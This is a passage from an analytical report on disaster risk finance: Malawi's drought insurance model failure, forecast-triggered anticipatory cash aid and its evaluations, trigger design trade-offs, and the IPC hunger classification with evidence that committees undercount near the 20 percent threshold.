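It took a survey of what farmers had planted, a separate count of hungry people and officials who had seen the fields to reveal this error. More accurate rainfall data or tamper-proof gauges could not have exposed it, because rainfall readings don't depend on what farmers plant. Testing the model against past droughts could also have been misleading, because the assumption of long-season maize was more accurate then. Reeves reports that the insurer suspected this in its own interim analysis, which said the team had concentrated on matching historic droughts rather than current farming. The threshold stayed at 1.39 million people even as an assumption behind it became outdated.

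Parts of the government expected El Niño, a Pacific warming that often brings drought to southern Africa, and advised farmers to plant short-season maize. According to e-Pact, a state programme gave about 1.8 million people seed for it. However, the government's insurance policy was still based on the old crop.

The advice may well have been sensible. After the failure, the insurer asked the World Bank to test how much Africa RiskView's results depended on its inputs. *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis Framework & Application to Africa RiskView* (Bavandi, 2017) recalculated Malawi's losses for 1984 to 2016, changing one input at a time. Of the plausible changes, altering the length of the growing season had the largest effect in bad years. It could cut the estimated loss by about $115m, compared with an average modelled loss of $78m in those years. This suggests that short-season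 maize would have done better in some earlier droughts, and that the timing of the 2015/16 dry spells was unusually bad for it.

### Was it only the maize?

The insurer's explanation is probably incomplete. Long-season maize had "survived the drought", according to VOA's *Drought Insurance 'An Experiment That Failed' in Malawi*, but the university's survey found low yields for both kinds of maize. In the same survey, 53 percent of farmers said high temperatures had made the dry spells worse, and 47 percent said heat had damaged their crops directly. The model did not use the season's actual temperatures. e-Pact found a convincing case that the choice of maize explained a significant part of the failure, but could not confirm that it explained all of it.

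Reeves identifies another weakness in the five-year baseline. Most of the previous five seasons had been drier than the historical average, so only two districts counted as abnormally dry in 2016. With such a baseline, a run of dry years makes the next drought look more normal, so a payout becomes less likely just as families are running out of reserves. In Bavandi's tests, a longer baseline mattered much less than the growing season, but those tests covered more than thirty years and don't show how much the baseline mattered in 2016.

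These are all model errors, or Type II basis risk, and they all lowered the 2016 estimate of people in need. Correcting the crop alone was enough to produce a payout, but the corrected estimate was still less than a third of the government's.

### ActionAid's case against the insurer

ActionAid called the eventual payment "too little, too late" and blamed defects in the model, the data and the process. The insurer rejected the findings and said it had worked closely with Malawian experts to customise the model.

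The payment was small, covering about 2 percent of the $395m that the government and the UN estimated the whole response would cost. But even the full $30m would have covered less than 8 percent, so this complaint is largely about how much cover Malawi bought. African Risk Capacity's *Lessons Learned* (2017) says its policies are designed to pay for only part of a response and to get it started quickly.

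Malawi bought the insurance mainly for speed. It had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and start distributing food by August, but the money arrived on 18 January 2017. Reeves argues that Malawi effectively made an economic loss, even though it received $3.4m more than it had paid in premiums, because late aid is worth so much less. The size of that loss is debatable.

The insurer's reply is true but incomplete. Malawians did help choose the crop, but e-Pact found that the software was too complex for most people to follow and that the insurer's specialists did much of the modelling behind the scenes. Consulting local experts is a weak safeguard if few of them can check the result. The process also had too little input from agronomists and from field staff who knew what farmers were planting. Some members of the working group said they would have advised waiting to buy the policy,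 while others said the group had agreed on the model. e-Pact concluded that the insurer and the government shared responsibility, which seems fair.

### The price of changing the answer

The contract had no agreed procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. After the season ended, the insurer replaced the crop assumption, issued an amended policy and paid under it. This helped Malawi, but the payout no longer depended only on rules set in advance.

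Accounts differ on how the payout came about. In September 2016 a Malawian newspaper reported that the finance minister had said a $4m payment was agreed. Reeves takes this as a sign of bargaining, but the insurer said it had not negotiated and had only decided to correct the crop in its model. In early November the German government, one of the insurer's main funders, insisted that the case not become a precedent for negotiating payouts when the agreed conditions had not been met.

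Germany had reason to worry, because a correction of $8.1m once every ten years would add $810,000 a year to expected payouts, or about 17 percent of Malawi's premium. Reinsurers had taken on more than half of the insurer's drought risk for 2015/16, and they would want a higher price if a policy could be rewritten after a bad harvest.

Corrections are also likely to be in the insured government's favour, because a government that gets nothing will ask for a review and one that has been overpaid has no reason to. Bavandi's results show that changing the crop assumed in the model can greatly reduce the modelled loss, so correcting every error would sometimes have cost Malawi money.

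It would have been hard to defend refusing to pay because the model assumed a crop that most farmers no longer grew. But the insurer could have avoided much of the damage to the rule by agreeing on a review procedure beforehand. The contract could have set how large a gap between the model's estimate and the government's count would trigger a review, who would survey the farmers, and when they had to finish. It could also have allowed the review to raise or lower the payout. Reeves suggests a separate fund for when the model clearly misses a drought, which would at least make the cost visible in advance.

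### Money waiting for a plan

The review caused most of the delay, but paperwork added to it, because the insurer releases a payout only after approving the government's plan for spending it. The insurer announced the $8.1m payout on 14 November 2016 and expected to approve the plan by the end of that month. Charlot and Mwamlima (2024), in *2022 Payout Process Evaluation in Malawi*, report that the government submitted the plan in December and the insurer's board approved it in early January. The payment came 65 days after the announcement.

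Malawi's treasury then held the money until March. Cash transfers began that month, but the purchases to refill the national grain reserve were delayed until December 2017.

The requirement served a purpose, because the treasury wanted to put the whole sum into grain reserves and some officials wanted to use it for the next two years' insurance premiums. The final plan gave $2.4m to cash transfers, $2.6m to beans and other pulses, and $3.1m to the reserves. Some help came before the payout, because the World Food Programme borrowed money to expand its cash transfers once it knew that the insurance money would repay the loan (e-Pact).

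### Regional policies and later payouts

Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016/17. Kenya also dropped out after paying $18m in premiums over two years without a payout, and then had a drought that would have triggered one.

In *Planned Improvements in Quality Assurance and Control to Africa RiskView* (2017), the insurer African Risk Capacity promised a checklist for the most important inputs, routine tests of how much they affect the result, and reviews of each country's model by outside experts. It also planned to start policies in southern and eastern Africa later, so that countries would have more time for the customisation they must repeat every year. These changes address the right problem, but a yearly review will detect a change of crop only if someone asks farmers what they are planting.

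Malawi returned to the scheme for 2020/21 with donor support. For the following season it divided the country into four regional "clusters", each with its own policy. A national total can hide a local drought. If one of four equal regions gets half its usual rain and the other three get 110 percent, the national average is still 95 percent. Malawi had this problem with an earlier World Bank-backed scheme, which used a national average and never paid out despite droughts. However, separate triggers will fire more often, so the same premium buys less cover in each region.

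In 2022 the new policies paid $14,249,461, the maximum, for a premium of $3m. Artemis' *Malawi to receive parametric drought insurance payout from ARC* credits the regional structure. That structure may deserve less credit, because the software estimated that 6.4 million people were affected, several times the 2015 policy's national threshold. The government's assessment was 3.82 million people at risk. The payout doesn't show that the model had become accurate, since its count was far too low in 2016 and about two thirds higher than the official one this time.

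The payment came early enough to plan for the hungry season, but the aid was generally two to four weeks late. Charlot and Mwamlima found that 329,347 households received maize, almost five times the 67,207 planned. To reach them, the government cut two months from the four or five months of food it had promised in the original districts.

The insurer made other payouts that year, including $7.1m to the World Food Programme in Mali and $10.7m to Madagascar after Cyclone Batsirai. Oxford Policy Management (2025) counts 11 countries that received a payout between 2020 and 2023.

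African Risk Capacity has also tested a product in Malawi and Zambia that pays when drought is forecast rather than at the end of the season, so that farmers could replant or get other help before the worst losses. It offers up to $6m of cover and did not pay out in its first year, according to Poole, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity*. Poole and colleagues warn that missed premiums, slow procurement or poor lists of recipients could each make the help arrive too late to be worth its cost, and they suggest that the insurer consider pausing development to work on speed.

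The product still uses Africa RiskView, so it depends on the same kind of assumptions. One interviewee in the study said planting in some regions had shifted to late October or November, and farmers sometimes had to wait until December for the rains. Sowing dates may therefore need checking as often as the choice of maize.

### What remains at household level

Even an accurate national model would leave many families exposed, because households in the same district can have very different losses. In *Index insurance quality and basis risk*, Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2016) measured this for livestock insurance in northern Kenya that pays herders according to an index for their area. They used data that tracked the same households over eight half-yearly seasons.

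On average, the insurance removed 63 percent of the risk of large losses that households shared with their neighbours. Policyholders still had an average of 69 percent of their total original risk, because so much of it came from events that affected individual households. For example, if half of a family's risk is shared, removing 63 percent of that half leaves about 69 percent of the total. Even a perfect index for the area would leave 50 percent.

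Jensen and colleagues studied insurance for individual herders, so their figures don't apply directly to a policy that pays a government. A government can send more of the money to the families that lost most, if it can find them. In Malawi in 2022, recipients had mixed views of how well the government did this. Some said the number of places given to their village did not match the severity of the drought there, and officials had not assessed every vulnerable family.

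## Aid released by weather forecasts

Malawi's insurance paid out after a drought had ruined the crop. Aid agencies now often try to help earlier through anticipatory action, which is aid that they plan and fund in advance and release on a forecast, before the disaster has had its full effect. Each plan sets out a forecast to watch, a threshold for acting on it, the agreed actions and the money to pay for them.

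### A flood plan in Bangladesh

In July 2020 the United Nations tested a plan to release aid based on forecasts on the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh, during the country's second-highest floods since 1989. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the plan worked.

The plan had a readiness trigger and an activation trigger, both based on forecasts for one river gauge. The readiness trigger required a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50 percent chance that the river would pass a level it reaches about once in five years and stay there for three days. It fired on 4 July, and the World Food Programme began phoning families on existing aid lists to check their names and mobile-money accounts. The activation trigger required a five-day forecast of water 85 centimetres above the government's danger level. It fired on 11 July and committed the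 agency to paying. Phone calls cost little, so it makes sense to start them on a weaker forecast than the one that releases the cash.

The agency sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to 23,434 families. More than half of them got it on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the gauge. Many villages flooded later, so the cash came on average seven days before the local peak. In 2019, similar payments reached families 100 days after the peak.

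Agencies now often release aid on the basis of forecasts. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) counts 146 activations in 54 countries, which released almost $120m, or about $12.50 for each person reached. The number of active plans rose from 154 to 262 in a year. CARE International's *The Gap Between Building Anticipatory Action Frameworks and Their Activation* (2026) cites the Hub's 2024 figures of 121 activations and more than 17 million people reached. By these figures, spending rose while the number of people reached fell by over 40 percent. The 2025 count leaves out people who received only a warning, which may explain some of the fall.

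### What early cash does for a household

The World Food Programme had time to hire only one mobile-money company, bKash, so families who were on the same lists as the recipients but had no working bKash account got nothing. Pople and colleagues could not choose recipients at random during an emergency, so they compared 2,235 of these households with 6,803 that the agency selected for payment, using phone interviews 10 to 12 weeks later.

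| Outcome | No cash | Early cash | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children ate three meals the day before | 80% | 84% | Yes |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% | Yes |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% | Yes |
| Lost goats, sheep or pigs | 31% | 28% | Yes |
| Diet score, from 0 to 112 | 39.5 | 39.8 | No |
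| Received money from relatives elsewhere | 8% | 9% | No |
| Paid hours of work per adult in the last week | 9.25 | 9.28 | No |

These gains are modest, as one would expect from two weeks' food money in a flood that lasted more than a month. The largest effect comes from a smaller survey in December, in which people recalled the flood itself. Among families without the cash, 29 percent said an adult had gone a whole day without eating, and families who received it were 62 percent less likely to say so. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the study, put that reduction at 36 percent and also reported better food consumption among adults, which the published paper does not find. It seems more certain that the cash reduced hunger than by how much.

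People with a working account may also differ from their neighbours in ways that help them through a flood. The recipients had slightly more schooling. When Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the gains in welfare were similar, but the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically clear.

A bigger limitation is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show that the same money would have done less good in October. In the abstract of an earlier version, *The importance of being early*, Pople, Hill and colleagues wrote that acting a day earlier near the flood peak improved welfare. The published version adds a question mark to the title and omits that sentence from the abstract.

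In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of timing by randomly assigning 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to get the same cash either within days of a flood or later. The payment was $115 in Nepal in 2022 and $41 in Bangladesh in 2024. The late payment came about six weeks after the flood's peak in Nepal and a month after it in Bangladesh, still sooner than the two to three months ordinary flood aid often takes.

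A few weeks after the flood, when only the early group had been paid, it was 4.2 percentage points more likely than the late group to have an acceptable diet, and its average diet score was 2.4 percent higher. Its symptoms of depression were 0.1 standard deviations lower, a small difference, and its life satisfaction was 0.18 higher. Once the late group had also been paid, the two groups looked alike, including at the final survey. Early payment did not lead to more assets or higher earnings outside farming.

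When groups paid at different times look alike, both may still be benefiting, or the money may have stopped helping either of them. To tell which, Christian and colleagues made a third group in Bangladesh wait until September for payment. In mid-August, about six weeks after the early payment, the early group still had better food security than the families who were waiting, and did at least as well as those who had just been paid. The early group was therefore better off for some weeks at the start and not measurably worse off later. That is a good reason to pay early, but it doesn't support larger claims that early payment changes the course of families' lives.

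The trial is also better evidence for paying quickly than for using forecasts. In Nepal the trigger fired on 8 October 2022, the river peaked on the 9th, and the first families received cash on the 11th. A trigger based on measured river levels, with the same prepared lists, might have worked nearly as well.

The trial also did not measure the cost of a wrong forecast, because the agency chose both groups before the flood and the flood came. If four in ten activations were false alarms, making $41 payments would cost about $68 per flooded household. The other $27 would still benefit very poor families, whereas an unnecessary evacuation would bring no such benefit.

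A randomised trial in north-east Nigeria found similarly mixed results. According to the International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes*, families ate much better after a payment than before it, whether the cash came before or after the flood. The committee also reports that families paid before the flood did more to prepare and invested more in productive assets.

### Five Red Cross activations

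Money released on a forecast helps only if it arrives early. In 2022 the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) began offering its national societies a simplified kind of plan for such funding, worth up to 220,000 Swiss francs. By June 2025 it had approved 21 of these plans, and five had been activated. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) reports that the hazard arrived in three cases: a cold wave in Kazakhstan, a heatwave in Greece and floods in Nigeria. The floods forecast for Nepal and Djibouti did not come. In two of the three cases where the hazard arrived, the plan was activated much closer to the event than intended, so staff had less time than they had counted on.

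Five activations, two of them false alarms, are too few to show much about how reliable these plans are. By a standard statistical test, the long-run share of false alarms could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. A list of activations also leaves out every disaster that should have triggered a plan but didn't.

One case in Djibouti exposed a delay in payment. The trigger fired on 14 November 2023, and the national society notified the IFRC the next day. The IFRC's money took seven days to arrive, and the programme of early action ended a day later. The society managed only because it started with its own funds. The flood did not come, but if it had, a poorer society might have had no money to carry out its approved plan, even though the forecast was correct.

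Pakistan's severe floods in 2025 showed that forecast-based aid depends on several things being ready at once. The country's simplified plan was not triggered because it covered the Kabul River basin, and much of the damage came from cloudbursts and flash floods outside the chosen areas. Triggers in a larger plan for the Chenab and Indus rivers were met on 29 and 31 August, but the IFRC did not give that plan final approval until the end of September, so the money could not be released. The German Red Cross and the German government paid instead.

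Approval is generally slow. Simplified plans are easier to write, but they took an average of 205 days from submission to approval, compared with 191 for full plans, mostly because national societies were revising their drafts.

### Plans that never fire

CARE International surveyed 24 people about 31 plans run by various organisations, and found that 16 had never fired. This is partly to be expected, because six of the 31 were still being developed and 11 of the finished ones dated only from 2025. A plan for a flood that comes once in five years on average has an 80 percent chance of not firing in its first year, and a 33 percent chance of not firing in its first five. A plan that fired every year would probably have too low a threshold.

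CARE International also found that at least 12 activations came within a year of a plan's completion, and that four plans were activated before they were finished. CARE suggests that readiness fades once project funding ends. Donors readily pay to build a plan, but often not for the training, stocks and monitoring that keep it usable. This explanation is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it, because nearly half of the finished plans were too new to have been activated much more than a year after completion.

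Madagascar's cyclone plan was three months old when Cyclone Fytia struck at the end of January 2026. The storm strengthened so quickly that it did not meet the triggers in time, and it hit nine regions before any money was released. Red Cross staff and the government's disaster agency immediately reviewed the thresholds and changed the plan, which then activated before Cyclone Gezani struck on 10 February. The revision was unusually quick, but one storm can't show whether the new thresholds are better or just easier to meet.

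In Ethiopia in 2024, forecasts repeatedly met the World Food Programme's flood triggers, but activation still needed approval from the authorities, who refused because the forecasts conflicted with the government's own data. If the agency and the government had agreed in advance on whose forecasts to use, they would have avoided the dispute, or at least had it when no flood was approaching.

Some plans also limit how often they can pay. Cameroon's cholera plan allows two activations in five years, which protects the fund's budget but leaves nothing for a third outbreak. In South Sudan, aid workers redesigned their triggers in response to worsening floods, large-scale displacement and cholera, according to the Climate Centre.

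### Three trade-offs in choosing a trigger

Thompson and Gibbins identify three trade-offs from 28 survey responses and six interviews with people who work on these schemes. They chose the interviewees for variety and do not claim that the sample is representative, so the sample is more useful for identifying problems than for showing how common they are.

A forecast usually becomes more certain as the event approaches, but the time left to act shrinks. If cash takes four days to deliver and the forecast reaches the 75 percent threshold only three days before a cyclone, the cash will always arrive a day late. The agency can close the gap by delivering faster, by accepting a lower probability and more false alarms, or by finding a better forecast. Agencies often have only two or three days to act before a cyclone, and until recently most schemes could do little in that time.

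Delivering faster is the option most under an agency's control. A World Food Programme official told CARE International that forecasts for East Africa's March-to-May rains become good enough only two weeks before March. The official wanted the agency to work out what it could usefully do in two weeks instead of pressing meteorologists for more lead time.

A detailed model can account for more of what makes a drought or flood harmful, but fewer people can understand or check it. One interviewee told Thompson and Gibbins that governments' failure to understand insurance based on modelled losses was a bigger barrier than the extra basis risk of a simpler approach. Another warned that when knowledge of a trigger "is concentrated among very few people", any problem gets blamed on the forecast. In Malawi, most officials could not follow the crop model that decided the country's drought insurance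 payout.

Malawi has since written a national plan for anticipatory action that uses only data the government holds. This makes the triggers easier to maintain but leaves out some good international forecasts. Simple triggers also have other limits. One survey respondent preferred several drought triggers, covering a late start to the rains, low total rainfall and conditions during the season, because different droughts call for different responses. Some simple triggers are also hard to share. A cyclone plan in Timor-Leste used the flight patterns of birds, which other agencies would struggle to monitor or connect to national warnings.

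A committee can respond to things that nobody thought to put in a formula, but two committees may treat the same forecast differently. A fixed trigger responds to a given forecast the same way every time, and can be faster.

Some hazards are very hard to tie to a fixed trigger. The Colombian Red Cross has a plan for people displaced by armed conflict, and one of its triggers is the minutes of an official committee. Armed groups sometimes use their influence to delay or suppress such documents. The plan is supposed to start helping people within 72 hours, so this trigger could fail when the fighting is worst.

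### Why reinsurers need a fixed trigger

The Start Network's two schemes make this last trade-off differently. The Start Fund's committee is somewhat accountable because its decisions are open to scrutiny, but Thompson and Gibbins note that deciding by committee can be slower and that groups have their own biases. Start Ready can buy reinsurance because its triggers are fixed.

Suppose a pool backs ten plans, each of which has a 20 percent chance of firing in a given year and costs $500,000 when it does. On average, two will fire each year. With $2m the pool can pay for four, and there is about a 3.3 percent chance that five or more will fire in the same year. A reinsurer that covers the fifth activation and any after it would pay about $20,000 a year on average, and it can set its price by adding a margin for its risk and costs.

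This assumes that the plans trigger independently. But one El Niño can bring drought to several countries, which makes a very bad year more likely and the cover more expensive. The reinsurer can use past weather to estimate that risk too.

It can't do the same for a committee. Thompson and Gibbins list among a committee's advantages that it can consider existing needs, politics and the state of the fund. The last of these would especially worry a reinsurer. Once the committee had approved four payments, the fifth would cost the pool nothing, so its members would have a strong reason to approve it. Even honest members might do so because they cared more about the people in danger than about the reinsurer's accounts.

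An organisation can sensibly run both kinds of scheme, as the Start Network does, with fixed triggers for hazards it can measure and a committee for the rest. The committee's money has to come from donors who accept that its spending is harder to predict.

### Acting when the trigger has not fired

The Red Cross is now considering how much judgement to allow in plans that already have a trigger. According to IFRC's review, managers of its emergency fund want more flexibility. The review recommends clarifying whether a society may activate a simplified plan when its formal trigger has not been met. The guidance would have to specify who can make that decision and what minimum information they need.

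Storms like Fytia are the best argument for releasing aid without waiting for the formula when forecasters can see that a cyclone is becoming dangerous in a way the thresholds don't cover. The World Food Programme showed some of this flexibility in Cuba before Hurricane Melissa in 2025. According to allAfrica's *How Anticipatory Action Helps People Prepare As Extreme Weather Strikes*, it began a logistics operation after the data had passed the readiness trigger and were approaching the action trigger. In Haiti, where the same storm did meet a threshold, the government and its partners sent warnings to 3.5 million people and cash to nearly 50,000.

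The argument against letting managers release money below the threshold is that agencies adopted triggers because people hesitate, disagree and fear blame. If managers have that choice, not acting becomes a personal decision again, and they can be blamed for every missed disaster. They may respond by releasing money too readily. The power to override a trigger can also be used to block a release, as Ethiopia's refusal showed.

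How much discretion officials have should depend on the size of the plan. A mistaken activation of a simplified plan costs at most 220,000 francs, and a fund that backs a few dozen of them can absorb some mistakes. A large pool with reinsurance can't let its managers decide when the reinsurer pays. A reasonable compromise would be to let a named official release a small, fixed share of the money when the forecast is below the threshold, enough to move supplies and call up volunteers, and keep the rest for when the trigger fires. The agency should record these early releases separately, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the official or the trigger was more reliable.

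IFRC's review also recommends that experts examine each trigger soon after it fires, because some thresholds and lead times have proved unrealistic. These examinations would be more useful if they also covered disasters for which the trigger did not fire. CARE International reports that the Red Cross has begun a separate study of those missed activations. The fund's 2025 revision of its procedures strengthens the minimum readiness requirements for its plans, according to IFRC.

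### What better hurricane forecasts would change

In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a hurricane model in *Nature* whose three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. An agency with a cyclone plan can use the improvement to act about a day sooner with the same confidence as before, or to act at the same time as before and be wrong less often, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

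An extra day of warning helps a great deal if a plan needs three days and previously had two, but much less if the money takes a week to arrive, as in Djibouti. In Nepal in 2022, if the flood forecast had set off the trigger a day earlier, the first cash would still have reached people the day after the peak, instead of two days after. Better forecasts also would not have sped up the approval of Pakistan's plan or led the Ethiopian government to accept foreign data.

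An average improvement may also hide poor results for the storms that matter most. Madagascar's triggers failed for Fytia because the storm strengthened so fast, so an agency there should want to know how a new model performs on storms like it. Thompson and Gibbins found that agencies do not routinely test how well a forecast predicts the specific quantity that fires their trigger, and often choose a forecast because it is available and from a reputable provider. They suggest that AI could help produce more local forecasts for places such as small islands and mountains, but agencies also need more local observations there to test the forecasts.

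A better model can upset a budget too, even if nobody touches the threshold. Suppose 100 storms approach a coast over several decades, and 20 of them do serious damage. The old model can only sort them roughly: it gives 50 storms a 40 percent chance of doing damage and the other 50 no chance. The new one gives 25 storms an 80 percent chance and the other 75 none. Both models are honest, since each implies 20 damaging storms, but they have very different effects on a fixed trigger:

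| Trigger threshold | Activations, old model | False alarms, old model | Activations, new model | False alarms, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 |

With a threshold of 30 percent, the new model halves the number of activations and still triggers aid for every damaging storm. With a threshold of 60 percent, the plan never activated under the old model but activates 25 times under the new one. Each activation costs $200,000, so the plan's cost over the period rises from nothing to $5m. The extra spending may be well worth it, because the old plan missed all 20 disasters, but a fund that had budgeted from the old record would run short.

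Threshold drift can come from a change in the forecast model rather than in the climate. An agency can guard against this by testing the new model on past storms before adopting it, then resetting the threshold and the budget together. If a reinsurer backs the plan, the contract must also specify which version of the model applies and what happens when the developer replaces it.

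## Hunger classifications that guide famine funding

A river gauge reading can trigger flood aid, but no instrument measures hunger. War, high prices, disease and failed rains can all cause it, and different survey questions often give conflicting results for the same families. Governments and aid agencies therefore ask committees to weigh the evidence and place each area in one of five phases, using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). The scale guides about $6bn of aid a year, according to *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Michelson and colleagues, 2025). In Somalia, IPC classifications have also triggered funding under a rule set in advance.

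### From a survey to a phase

The descriptions below follow *What is the IPC?* by the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a hunger monitor that the US government funds.

| Phase | Name | A typical household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | Meets its needs without unusual measures |
| 2 | Stressed | Eats just enough but can't afford some other essentials |
| 3 | Crisis | Goes short of food, or avoids it by selling what it needs to earn a living |
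| 4 | Emergency | Goes very short of food, or avoids it only by desperate measures |
| 5 | Famine | Has almost no food and no way left to get any |

Each country has a working group of analysts from the government, UN agencies and charities, which meets two to four times a year. The analysts start with household surveys of what people have eaten, how hungry they have been and what they have given up to get food. A reference table links survey scores to phases. On the Household Hunger Scale, which runs from 0 to 6, a score of 2 or 3 suggests Phase 3 and a score of 4 suggests Phase 4. The analysts also consider prices, harvests, fighting and disease, and debate until they agree on the share of people in each phase, though the IPC's technical manual doesn't require unanimity. An organisation that disagrees can record its view, and if the dispute concerns Phase 4 it can ask for an outside review.

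Analysts assign the whole area the most severe phase that at least 20 percent of its people have reached. Suppose a district of one million people has 15 percent in Phase 3 and 6 percent in Phase 4. That puts 21 percent in Phase 3 or worse, so the district is in Phase 3. If the analysts had put 13 percent in Phase 3, the total would be 19 percent and the district would be in Phase 2, although 190,000 people were in crisis or worse.

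The 20 percent line is a workable administrative compromise, and nothing about hunger changes between 19 and 20 percent. A much lower line would classify so many poor districts as in crisis that the label would not help donors choose between them. With a line at 50 percent, a district would not get the label until half its families were going hungry or selling their animals and tools.

A famine classification also requires acute malnutrition to reach 30 percent and two people in every 10,000 to be dying each day, or 200 deaths a day in a district of one million. *Rethinking current famine classification* criticises the system for recognising mass starvation only when it is well advanced. A fund meant to prevent famine therefore has to act on the earlier phases.

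Most donors treat the phases as advice. Phase 3 means people need urgent help, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay. Lentz and colleagues cite estimates that funding in 2023 fell 33 to 53 percent short of the need.

### A trigger for Somalia

In Somalia, a UN and World Bank drought plan releases money from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) when IPC projections cross a threshold. *Anticipatory Action Somalia* (2021), a summary by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, sets out the trigger. The projections must put more than 20 percent of the population in Phase 3 or worse. They must also show either a further 5 percent increase in that group or more than 2.5 percent of the population in Phase 4 or worse.

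An earlier version, *Anticipatory Action Plan For Drought in Somalia* (2020), joined the three conditions with a plain "AND" and "OR". This could mean that the Phase 4 condition, described as a fail-safe, was enough to release money alone, or that another condition also had to be met. With 15 percent of people in Phase 3 or worse, including 3 percent in Phase 4, the fund would have paid only under the first reading. OCHA's summary resolved this ambiguity by adding the word "either", but it doesn't explain whether "a further 5%" means five percentage points, from 21 to 26 percent, or a twentieth, from 21 to about 22 percent.

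Once the projections meet the plan's trigger, the UN's humanitarian coordinator has a day to check whether any local data contradict them and whether drought is the main cause. If drought isn't the main cause, many of the planned activities won't be useful. The remaining steps, from estimating the impact to approving the payment, should take 12 or 13 days.

The projections met the drought plan's trigger in June 2020 because of locusts, floods and the Covid-19 pandemic, not drought. The UN's emergency relief coordinator released $15m anyway, and agencies adapted the plan by spraying against locusts, vaccinating goats and giving cash to displaced families in Mogadishu, where money from relatives abroad was dwindling. Axiom's *Beneficiary Assessment for Independent Evaluation of Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia* (2021) concluded that food security might not be the best trigger for such a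 plan, because so many things can affect it. That is a fair criticism of a drought plan, but cash helps hungry families whatever the cause, and a trigger based on rainfall alone would have missed this emergency.

In February 2021 the trigger fired again, this time for drought.

| | June 2020 | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected in Phase 3 or worse | 3.5m (22%) | 2.65m (21.5%) |
| Main causes | Locusts, floods, Covid-19 | Drought |
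| Money allocated | $15m | $20m |
| People reached | 638,718 | 661,166 |

The percentages in the table imply different populations for Somalia. If 3.5 million people are 22 percent of the population, the total is about 15.9 million, but the 2021 figures imply 12.3 million. With the larger population, the 2021 projection would have been under 17 percent and the trigger would not have fired, just before what CERF describes as one of the most severe droughts in the region. The trigger's wording specifies the percentage but not which population estimate to use.

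CERF made the second allocation on 19 February, and the money reached agencies in April, at the start of the three months that the projection covered. That was much slower than the planned two weeks, but still early enough to drill 28 boreholes. In Axiom's survey on the 2020 aid, people said they had known 5 to 15 weeks ahead that a crisis was coming, and many wanted help sooner.

The first activation may have been a false alarm. IPC (2020) later estimated that 1.3 million people were in Phase 3 or worse between July and September, 2.2 million fewer than projected. In CERF's report on the allocation, the UN's coordinator credits the $15m, together with $181m from other sources, with keeping 500,000 people out of the crisis and emergency phases. Even if that is right, aid explains less than a quarter of the difference. The World Food Programme's cash project did not begin until 20 July, so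 much of the aid came too late to explain the low numbers that summer. The projection was probably too high, or conditions improved in ways the analysts had not expected.

When a predicted food crisis doesn't happen, it is often hard to tell whether the assessment was wrong or aid prevented the crisis. Hope Michelson, who co-wrote the study, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that if assessments are "correct and effective, they're always wrong". An evaluator would need to compare places that received aid with similar places that didn't, and a national plan rarely leaves any without aid.

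Somalia also has a broader national preparedness plan, which was first activated in February 2026. According to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026), the activation brought in $50m from the bank's crisis fund.

### Too many areas at 15 percent

A committee that chooses the number may be tempted to put it on the convenient side of the threshold. Economists look for this kind of behaviour in tax records. If a higher tax rate starts at an income of $50,000 and far more people report $49,000 than $51,000, some of them have probably adjusted their income or their tax return. Economists call this pile-up beside a threshold bunching.

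Lentz and colleagues examined whether the 20 percent threshold influenced committees' estimates in 9,394 IPC assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. Most committees round their estimates to the nearest 5 percent, so the researchers counted the areas at each 5 percent step. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the steps near 20 percent, to estimate how many areas would fall at those steps if there were no threshold.

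| Share of people in Phase 3 or worse | Number of areas, compared with the curve |
|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer (not statistically clear) |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

The surplus of areas at 15 percent roughly equals the shortfall at the next three steps up, which suggests that committees often mark an area down to just below the 20 percent line. If they were exaggerating hunger to attract aid, the surplus should be at 20 percent or just above it.

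The method assumes that the true shares would follow a smooth curve across thousands of areas. Committees may simply prefer certain numbers, and the data also have a surplus at 50 percent. But 15 is no rounder than 20, and the bunching persisted when the researchers used other curves and looked at unrounded estimates.

In a manuscript of the paper, Lentz and colleagues also write that 46 percent of areas now in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3, which overstates their result. If the curve predicts 100 areas at 15 percent and there are 146, the surplus is 46 out of 146, or 32 percent. That share applies only to areas at 15 percent, not to all of Phase 2.

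### The larger gap

Bunching accounts for only a small part of the apparent undercount. For 1,849 of the assessments, in 15 countries, Lentz and colleagues also had the survey results the committees had used. Each indicator implies a share of people in Phase 3 or worse, so the researchers averaged these shares and compared the result with the official figure. The averages implied 293.1 million people, while the official total was 226.9 million, lower by 66.2 million, or more than a fifth. Both totals count people again each time a committee reassesses their area, so neither is the number of people who were hungry at one time.

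The researchers roughly estimate that marking down areas near the 20 percent line explains only 6.5 percent of the gap. Most of the gap comes from areas well away from the line.

The gap was largest where the indicators disagreed most. Kathy Baylis, a co-author, told UC Santa Barbara that committees worry about accusations of exaggeration, "so, when in doubt, they undercount". The researchers found no similar undercount of people in Phase 4 or worse, where the guidance is clearer. That fits her explanation, although the researchers could not observe the committees' discussions.

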